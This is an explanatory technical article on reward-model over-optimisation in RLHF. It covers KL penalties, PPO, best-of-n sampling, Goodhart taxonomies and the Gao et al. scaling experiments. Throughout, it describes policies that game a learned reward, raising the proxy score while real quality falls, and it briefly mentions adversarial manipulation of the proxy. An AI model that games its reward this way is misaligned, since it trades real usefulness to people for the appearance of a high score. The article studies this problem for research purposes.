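# Over-optimisation of learned reward models in RLHF, and how learning rate and training length affect it

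## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an introductory textbook, describes the method as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. Having people judge every answer during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers train a second model to predict human judgements, and then train the language model to raise the second model's score. This score only approximates what people want. Raising it improves the text up to a point, after which the score can keep climbing while the text becomes stranger, more repetitive or less useful. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

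Training a language model to be less toxic is a simple example. In Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, the model receives the opening words of a sentence and writes a continuation. An existing classifier that labels text "neutral" or "toxic" then scores the continuation, and its raw output for "neutral" becomes the reward. This reward has no term for grammar or coherence. The rating guidelines in *CausalDetox* (2026), a paper on reducing toxic output, treat fluency and toxicity as independent, so a perfectly non-toxic output can still be incoherent. A language model trained on this reward can therefore keep raising its score with sentences that no person would write.

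A probability of "neutral" cannot exceed 1, so a model that already reaches 0.99 can gain almost nothing more. The raw output, or logit, has no upper limit, so the score can keep rising long after a reader would stop noticing any toxicity in the text. Hugging Face chose the logit because training converged more smoothly with it than with the probability.

When these runs go badly wrong, the results are easy to spot. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters among the symptoms. Milder cases are harder to spot because each sentence still reads well enough on its own.

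### From demonstrations to a reward model

The full pipeline starts with a pretrained language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and therefore to every possible response. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a range of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made two passes over a set of these demonstrations before their reinforcement learning experiments. Developers then use one copy of the fine-tuned model as the starting point of the policy and keep a second copy frozen as the reference policy, so that they can measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

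Next comes the preference data. A labeller sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better. The reward model has to turn many such choices into a single number for any response, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the model takes the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ to be

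P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the labeller actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

If the two responses score equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. To compare reward models, Gao and colleagues shifted each one's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero.

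The loss is computed only on pairs of responses written by an earlier model, so training does not constrain the reward model's scores for text unlike those pairs.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model repeats a loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then generates a new batch of responses. In the simplest version, the reward model stays fixed throughout training, while the responses it scores change as the policy changes.

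The toxicity example uses no preference data. Instead, an off-the-shelf classifier trained on texts with labels such as "toxic" and "neutral" supplies the score that would otherwise come from the preference model. The optimiser needs only a number for each response, whatever its source, but changing the source changes the gap between proxy and purpose. A preference model learns from people who could mark down a garbled answer, whereas the people who labelled hate speech for a classifier were answering a narrower question. Someone who deploys a chatbot wants text that is readable and relevant as well as inoffensive. The proxy should track the gold reward, which in practice is human judgement and in some experiments is a larger reward model that stands in for it.

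### The objective and the KL penalty

If the loop only raised the score, the policy could go anywhere. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for drift, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course based on the book, gives it in its standard form:

objective = expected proxy reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and λ sets the price per unit. (Many papers write β for the same coefficient.)

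A prompt with only two possible responses is enough to show how the measure behaves. Response A is an ordinary sentence and response B an odd one. The reference policy gives A a probability of 99% and B 1%, and training has shifted the policy to 10% and 90%. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's own responses:

0.9 × log(0.90 / 0.01) + 0.1 × log(0.10 / 0.99) ≈ 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82 nats,

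where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Had the reference policy started at 50% each, a shift to 90% for B would have cost only 0.37 nats. Making a rare response common is expensive, then, and leaning towards a response that was already common is cheap.

Now suppose the proxy score for B is one point higher than for A. Raising B's probability from 1% to 90% increases the expected reward by 0.89. At λ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.19, so the shift raises the objective by 0.70. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1.91, so the same shift lowers the objective. Neither the reward nor the penalty depends on whether B is really better than A. The penalty restrains all movement away from the reference policy, good or bad, so it can limit the damage from a faulty score but cannot correct the score itself.

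A real policy has too many possible responses to list, so developers estimate the divergence. They sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the difference. Practitioners watch this number during training, and Lambert says a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. The penalty is optional. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty, and Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools also omit it.

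### PPO and best-of-n

The most common algorithm for the update step in classic RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates each batch of responses before it is updated, so the batch becomes a poor guide to further updates once the policy has changed a lot. PPO therefore limits how much the policy can improve its training objective using any one batch.

A separate value model keeps a running estimate of the score a response will get. If the response scores higher than estimated, the PPO update raises the probability of each of its tokens. For every token, PPO computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. This ratio starts at 1. With the common clip range of 0.2, raising the ratio above 1.2 does not improve the training objective any further, so the token stops contributing to the weight update. If the response scores lower than estimated, the token stops contributing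 once the ratio falls below 0.8.

Clipping only loosely limits the ratio, because all tokens share the same weights and a single large step can carry a ratio far past the cut-off before clipping has any effect. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual for one implementation, gives 1.0 as the healthy value for the average ratio and treats values such as 2.0, 1,000 or 0.1 as a sign that updates are too drastic.

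Clipping also compares the policy only with its own recent version, not with the reference policy, so many small steps can take the policy very far from where it started. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, the distance d, grew roughly in proportion to training length.

Best-of-n sampling optimises against the same score without changing the model's weights. The model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, the divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which can be derived as follows. If every response the model might give is ranked by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best, a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of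 n samples falls at u with density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n may be the best and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the total is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence for best-of-n is 1.4 nats with 10 samples, 5.9 with 1,000, and about 10 with 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain in score, so the same number of nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

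Gao and colleagues illustrate best-of-n sampling against a small, weak reward model with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy, and at 30,000 samples a sentence about potholes scored 0.55 on the gold model, above the sponge. As that score illustrates, the gold standard in such experiments is itself a model and can misjudge answers. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises and then falls smoothly enough for the paper to fit curves to it.

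### What the training settings control

The learning rate η scales each update to the weights. Doubling it roughly doubles the size of a small step, but if a step is too large, the direction computed at its start is no longer right by its end. Hugging Face warns in its toxicity tutorial that the largest models collapsed easily when the learning rate was too high. The default in its PPO manual is 3 × 10⁻⁶, about a seventeenth of the company's default for ordinary training.

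Batch size is the number of responses that each update averages over. A larger batch makes the direction of the update less noisy, which fits the tutorial's observation that larger mini-batches gave smoother convergence. For a fixed number of sampled responses, a larger batch also means fewer updates.

The number of updates is the most direct measure of training length, but people often report sampled responses ("episodes") or epochs instead. A benchmark run in the PPO manual samples 1,000,000 responses. In batches of 64, that makes 62,500 updates with four passes over each batch, or 15,625 with one. "Epoch" is ambiguous because it can mean a pass over the whole set of prompts or over one freshly sampled batch. The policy generates new responses on each pass over the prompts, while repeated passes over one batch reuse the same responses even as the policy drifts away from the version that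 generated them, which clipping is meant to limit.

Learning rate and training length both affect how far the policy moves from its starting point. Under the manual's default schedule, the learning rate falls linearly over the run. Doubling the planned length therefore also raises the learning rate at every step after the first, so a comparison between a short run and a long one is partly a comparison of learning rates.

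### Four ways for a run to fail

The main failures can be distinguished using four curves: the proxy reward on the training prompts, the proxy reward on held-out prompts, the gold reward, and the KL divergence from the reference policy. The table shows the typical pattern for each failure.

| Failure | Proxy reward, training prompts | Proxy reward, held-out prompts | Gold reward | KL divergence |
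|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | rises | rises | rises, then falls | keeps growing |
| Overfitting to the training prompts | rises | levels off or falls | levels off or falls | keeps growing |
| Underfitting | nearly flat, or still rising at the end | nearly flat, or still rising at the end | still below the peak it could reach | small |
| Training collapse | usually plunges, occasionally jumps | usually plunges, occasionally jumps | plunges | shoots up |

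The second column of curves is the main way to distinguish over-optimisation from overfitting. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that an over-optimised model has improved at the proxy objective, and that the improvement carries over to the validation set. An overfitted policy has learned something specific to its training prompts, so its score drops on new ones. Collapse tends to be visible in the KL curve, often within a few updates, whereas over-optimisation develops gradually.

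Gold reward is the curve developers most often lack, because measuring it requires human judges or a second reward model. Without it, a healthy run and an over-optimised one can look identical. According to the PPO manual, the penalised reward should keep rising if training works as intended. Checking this helps catch bugs, but the penalised reward also rises while a run is over-optimising. Some substitutes for gold reward take fewer resources, such as perplexity, a rough measure of disfluency that has its own faults.

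Writers disagree about how separate over-optimisation and overfitting are. They usually start from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of this law, in which the measure is the score on a finite set of samples and the real aim includes performance on new samples. Training hard on the first eventually harms the second. Lambert distinguishes the two failures, arguing that in overfitting both scores measure the same task on different data, while in over-optimisation the metric "was never quite right". Elsewhere in his book he uses "over-optimization" more loosely, for any case where a model learns so much from a reward that its performance outside the training distribution drops.

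The two positions are compatible, since a broad law can cover distinct cases, but the distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation is hard to maintain once the reward model's own training is considered. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained one preference model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model did not carry over to the second. The two models had the same task and differed only in their data, which fits Lambert's definition of overfitting, yet he presents the result as over-optimisation. Both descriptions fit, because the reward model had overfitted its preference data and training then over-optimised the policy against the resulting errors.

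The narrow terms are more useful for repairing a run, because the remedies differ. More varied prompts help when a policy has overfitted its prompts, but do little when the score rewards the wrong thing. A lower learning rate can prevent a collapse, but if the reward model is faulty, it may only delay the point at which the gold reward starts to fall.

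## Theory: why optimising an imperfect reward can make outputs worse

A run can over-optimise even when the code has no bugs and the updates are stable. The KL-penalised objective has an exact optimal policy, and a single large error in the reward model can be enough to make that policy produce mostly bad text.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one prompt. Let p(y) be the reference policy's probability for response y, q(y) the trained policy's probability, and r(y) the proxy reward. The objective is

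Σ q(y) r(y) − λ Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y)).

The policy that maximises it turns out to be

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) × exp(r(y)/λ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that nothing beats q*, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = λ log(q*(y)/p(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the whole objective into

λ log Z − λ × KL(q ‖ q*).

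The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so q* is the one best policy. Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, describes the formula as the foundation of methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

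To see what tilting does, suppose a toxicity classifier scores three possible replies to a prompt. The reference policy gives a polite reply (reward 2) with probability 0.70, a toxic reply (reward −2) with probability 0.2999, and a meaningless fragment that the classifier happens to score highly (reward 6) with probability 0.0001.

| λ | Polite reply | Toxic reply | Fragment | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
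|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0.01% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 94.4% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 1.79 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 70.1% | 0.01% | 29.9% | 3.19 | 2.39 |
| 0.4 | 24.1% | under 0.001% | 75.9% | 5.04 | 6.52 |

If only the polite reply is useful, its share of the outputs is the gold reward. As λ falls to 1, the tilt mostly removes toxic replies, as the developers wanted. Below λ = 1, almost no toxic replies remain, and the only way to increase the proxy reward is to produce the fragment more often. At λ = 0.5, the polite reply has the same share as at the start, although the average proxy reward is 2.4 points higher.

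The change is abrupt because the formula is exponential. The fragment starts out 7,000 times rarer than the polite reply, and the tilt multiplies its relative share by exp(4/λ). The two become equally likely when 4/λ = log 7,000, at λ ≈ 0.45. In general, a response that is m times rarer than another becomes equally likely when its reward is λ log m higher. Rarity is therefore weak protection, since at λ = 0.05 a response a million times rarer needs a reward only 0.7 points higher.

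Only the ratio r/λ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. A value of λ copied from another project can give a much weaker penalty if the new reward model's scores are more spread out.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for bounded rewards and a finite set of responses, all the probability moves to the top-scoring responses as λ approaches zero. This would happen even with a perfect reward. Raheja and Pochhi's survey calls this loss of variety "preference collapse", because responses that only a minority prefers disappear. Repetitive output alone therefore does not show that the reward was wrong.

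The formula does not include learning rate or training length. It gives the best of all possible distributions, whereas a real run has to approach that distribution through sampling. In 5,000 samples from the reference policy, there is a 61% chance that the fragment never appears. Until it does, its score cannot directly influence an update, although updates on similar text may make it more likely through shared weights. A short run can therefore end with a mostly polite policy even at λ = 0.4, where the optimal policy mostly produces the fragment.

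Suppose an idealised algorithm has no KL penalty against the reference policy, and each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr), where η is the learning rate and r is the reward, then rescales. After T updates, the policy is proportional to p(y) × exp(ηT r(y)), which is the tilted policy with λ = 1/(ηT). In the example, a run with ηT = 1 ends with 98.5% polite replies. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of updates lowers the share to 70.1%, and multiplying either by 2.5 lowers it to 24.1%. The equivalence is not exact for PPO, which estimates rewards from samples, clips its updates and changes weights that all responses share, but it gives a reason to expect a higher learning rate and a longer run to shift the policy in the same direction.

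### Noise in the score

Not every error in a reward model leads to fragments. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise that has nothing to do with quality. Choosing high-scoring responses then selects partly for quality and partly for luck, much as the top scorers in an exam tend to be both able and fortunate. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a name from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and give a formula for it:

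expected gold = mean gold + (proxy − mean gold − mean noise) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

The formula is exact when gold reward and noise are independent and both normally distributed. The best prediction of gold reward from gold-plus-noise is then a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of gold-plus-noise. That covariance equals the variance of gold, which gives the fraction at the end of the formula. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for noise confined to a very narrow range.

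If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a proxy gain of 4 predicts a gold gain of 2. If the noise has nine times the variance of the gold reward, the same proxy gain predicts a gold gain of only 0.4.

Tilting the policy splits the increase in proxy reward between gold reward and noise in the same way. Tilting a normal distribution with variance 1 raises its mean by 1/λ, so at λ = 0.5, gold reward and noise each rise by 2 and the proxy rises by 4. The KL divergence is 4 nats, half of which comes from the shift in noise.

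The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions more proxy reward always means more gold reward on average. This kind of noise makes optimisation less efficient and makes the proxy overstate the improvement, but it cannot turn the gold curve downwards. Gao and colleagues did see their gold curves turn downwards, so they concluded that either the noise broke the assumptions or some other mechanism was at work.

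Causal Goodhart, another type in the taxonomy, behaves much like the noisy case. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Padding an answer then raises the score without making it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy manipulates the proxy, could be much worse, but Gao and colleagues judged that the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for it. They expected extremal Goodhart to explain most of the fall they measured.

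### Text unlike the reward model's training data

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads the policy to produce text for which the relationship between proxy and gold no longer holds. Gao and colleagues again use length as their example. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

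A reward model can test well before optimisation and still give high scores to worthless answers. Let L be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose its true quality is 4L − L², which peaks at 200 words and falls to zero at 400. The labelled answers run from 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can only represent a straight line. If lengths are spread evenly over that range, the least-squares fit is about 0.92 + 2L. Within the range, this line is never off by more than 0.17 and ranks every pair of answers correctly, so a held-out test on similar answers would show perfect ranking accuracy. At 400 words, however, it gives a score of about 8.9, although the true quality is zero.

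More labels from the same range would not help, because they would only estimate the same rising line more precisely. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument in general form. With unlimited preference data from the starting policy, training finds the reward-model parameters that minimise the loss on that policy's responses. After the first update, the policy produces a different mix of responses, which other parameters would usually fit better. Standard RLHF keeps the old reward model, so the direction of its updates is generally wrong even with unlimited data. In the length example, a line fitted to answers of 250 to 350 words would slope downwards, and training would push the policy towards shorter answers instead of longer ones.

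The argument depends on the assumption that no setting of the reward model reproduces human preferences exactly. If the model in the example could represent curves, it would learn the true one from enough data and be right at every length. The assumption is reasonable for a neural network imitating people, but the theoretical result is still limited. The "optimum" that RLHF may miss is the best policy according to the best available reward model for the new responses, and that model is itself imperfect. The inequality also does not show how large the loss is or imply that gold reward must fall at any point in training.

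Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's responses would address the mismatch but require more labelling. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old labels. For each response in a pair, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy, then multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight. If both responses have become three times as probable, the pair counts nine times. In principle, this recovers the loss on the current policy's responses without new labels. However, a few pairs can get very large weights, and the paper's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight allowed. The correction needs more labels as the policy moves further from its starting point.

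In a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a very small reward network, ordinary training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Retraining the reward network with the full weights, and repeating this as the policy changed, brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

The language-model experiments are harder to interpret as evidence for the theory. To limit the weights, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy after each round. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, a gold reward model preferred the corrected policy's summaries to the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%,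 moving only the KL reference scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Much of the improvement may therefore come from letting the policy move further from its starting point. The weighting probably also helps, but single runs are weak evidence for that. Ackermann and colleagues also say that their correction does not guarantee an optimal policy.

### Rare responses with enormous errors

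The fragment in the first example had an error of a few points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and examines what happens when the error has no practical limit and is heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of the error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

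If the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy meets both. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for a chosen constant c, and scaling down the probability of all other responses. These responses each score above t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the reference policy's original probability of scoring above t.

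With c = 2 and a power-law tail P = 1/t³, the construction at t = 100 raises the probability of a score above 100 from one in a million to 2%. This increases the average reward by about 3 points, with a KL divergence of 0.18 nats. At t = 10,000, the same gain requires only 0.004 nats. With an exponential tail, P = exp(−t), a gain of about 2 points requires about 2 nats at either threshold, because the higher scores are rarer by enough to cancel out the extra reward.

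If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy must have nearly the same average utility. The proxy reward can then be very large while the text is no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that all the improvement is lost. The theorem does not predict text worse than the starting point. The tilting formula also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because the average of exp(r/λ) is infinite, so Z does not exist and no value of λ gives a best policy.

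The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for keeping only responses that score above a threshold, assuming slightly stronger conditions on the tails and that error is independent of utility. The score is the sum of utility and error, so if error has a much heavier tail, a response with an extremely high score is almost certain to have an extreme error and ordinary quality.

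Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite conclusion if they are also independent of quality. The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp((utility + error)/λ) splits into one factor for utility and one for error. Tilting then moves utility exactly as it would if there were no error at all. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the penalty weakens, average utility grows without limit, provided utility has no upper bound. (For the split to work at every small λ, the tails must thin out faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's do.)

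The doubtful assumption is that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a reward model that is noisy only about mediocre responses and exact about all others. The very highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors, since an outstanding response scores only what its quality merits. The fragment is a cruder case of the same problem, with the largest error attached to a useless response.

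Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found no clear evidence of them. Starling, the larger model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. On random token sequences, the smaller model's scores looked normal, but Starling's result was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings also found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. These measurements are only indirect evidence about the error because they concern the whole reward, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

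These results do not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw, because light-tailed, independent errors should not produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is dependence between error and quality. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones too. Dependence seems more likely because it alone can produce the fall in the length example, where each word past 200 makes the error larger and the answer worse.

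A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem is therefore relevant in practice only if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern over a wide enough range. Capping the reward removes the catastrophic case, which is one reason to train on a classifier's probability instead of its unbounded raw output. But a cap does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation, which occurs in the fragment example even though no reward there exceeds 6.

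The proof also shows only that bad policies exist near the reference policy, not that training would find one. At t = 10,000 in the power-law example, the reference policy produces a suitable response once in a trillion samples, and PPO can learn directly only from responses it samples. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together.

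### Hitting a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fixed disagreement between two rewards can be enough to make the gold reward rise and then fall, even without noise or unfamiliar text. This happens because of the shape of the space in which policies move.

The analysis uses small decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. Each policy is represented by a list of numbers recording how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, so any reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and the policies that never randomise sit at its corners. The disagreement between the proxy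 and true rewards is the angle θ between their directions, measured within the space that the policies occupy.

On a map where the proxy reward rises fastest due east and the true reward rises fastest 60° north of east, walking one unit east in open space gains 1 unit of proxy reward and cos 60° = 0.5 units of true reward. If a wall running 45° south of east then blocks the path, the fastest way to keep raising the proxy is to follow the wall. Each unit along it still gains 0.71 units of proxy reward but loses 0.26 units of true reward, because the direction of travel is now 105° away from the direction in which the true reward rises fastest.

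If the wall had run only 20° south of east, the true reward would have kept rising. It can start to fall only when the deflection exceeds 90° − θ, or equivalently, when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ. That gain never increases along the path of steepest ascent, so the danger grows as optimisation continues.

Under the resulting stopping rule, the optimiser divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy would move before taking each step, and stops if the result is below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. With θ = 60°, the limit on the map is 0.87, so training would stop at the first wall but not at the second. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the optimiser's gain per unit of distance keeps declining, this rule gives the best worst-case result of any policy on the path. The worst case is taken over all true rewards of a given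 size within angle θ of the proxy.

They tested the idea on grid worlds, branching trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, so over-optimisation was common but far from inevitable. With the rule it never happened, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle would fall, even when most of the others would still rise. In the random problems the median loss was close to zero, which suggests that a minority of very early stops caused most of the average loss.

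This proof does not provide a comparable guarantee for PPO on a language model. It applies to an optimiser that follows the path of steepest ascent, and Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to follow a similar path but do not prove it. Even in their small problems, computing the exact path was impractical, so they approximated it. The distance used in the proof also differs from the distance d that RLHF practitioners derive from KL divergence, so replacing one with the other would lose the guarantee.

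The largest practical obstacle is estimating θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements, or the method and amount of data used to learn the reward. An estimate that is too high makes training stop earlier than necessary, while one that is too low can leave the final policy as over-optimised as one trained with no stopping rule.

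## Experiments with a known standard of quality

Theory can explain why gold reward might fall, but it does not predict when the fall will start during PPO training of a real language model. Measuring the fall with human judges is expensive because individual preferences are noisy and neighbouring stages of a run differ only slightly. Each point on the curve therefore needs many labels, and fitting a formula needs many points. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human labellers.

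### A reward model in place of people

Their gold standard was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system built by OpenAI. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, and in every pair the answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 labelled pairs. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two even smaller ones did barely better than chance, so the researchers dropped them.)

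They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n. The optimisation used only the proxy's scores. The gold model scored the responses separately, so the researchers could plot both rewards against the distance d from the initial policy. They scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 0.5 is an improvement of half a standard deviation over the initial policy.

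In this design the gold reward is correct by definition, and the labels contain no careless or inconsistent choices. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, the cause must be something the proxy failed to learn from its labels.

### The two curves and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each:

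best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, and α and β are positive numbers estimated from the data. A larger α means a steeper early gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The formulas use d because KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift in the policy, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). For PPO the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance the bracket in the PPO formula equals β, so the gold reward is βd.

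The values of α and β here are invented to illustrate the scale. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 0.8 when d = 2 (4 nats, or about 150 samples). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gain from PPO peaks at 0.74 when d ≈ 7.4 (55 nats).

The shape on either side of the peak does not depend on α or β. If x is the distance as a multiple of the best distance, the share of the maximum gain is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for PPO:

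| Distance d, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of maximum gain | PPO: share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

The PPO curve is fairly flat near its peak. Because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates in these runs, a run half as long as the best one would still get about 85% of the available gain. A run twice as long would lose 39% of that gain, and one 2.7 times as long would end no better than it started.

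Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and then tested it by running the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The new results fitted the curve well. Few results in this field have passed a test of this kind, although the extrapolation was short in terms of d, which grew only from 2.4 to 3.2 as the number of samples grew sixtyfold.

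The PPO formula has weaker support. The researchers fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and checked the fit against the rest, but they had chosen the formula by trying several on their data. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they say it probably does not hold near the starting point. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the new curve extrapolated much worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising, roughly in proportion to d at large distances.

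If the starting policy's gold rewards follow a normal distribution, the average gold reward can improve at most in proportion to d. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that, when the distribution has standard deviation σ, a policy K nats from the starting policy can improve the average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or 1.41σd. This limit applies even with a perfect reward model. Real gold rewards fit the normal assumption only loosely. On the four prompts examined in the paper, the scores were skewed towards low values.

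### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. The trends were regular enough to predict the highest gold reward attainable with a proxy of a given size.

Under PPO, the best distance depends exponentially on β, so a small change in β moves it a lot. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.10 to 0.09 moves the best distance from 55 to 106 nats and raises the maximum gain from 0.74 to 0.93. A developer who switched to a slightly better reward model but kept the old stopping point would miss part of that improvement.

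Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the early slopes of the proxy and gold curves to noise, and most of β to errors on text outside the proxy's training distribution. If so, the decline of β with size means that larger reward models are more accurate on unfamiliar text. This attribution is an interpretation of the fitted curves, because the experiment did not separate the two kinds of error. More preference data also helped, though its effect on the coefficients was less regular.

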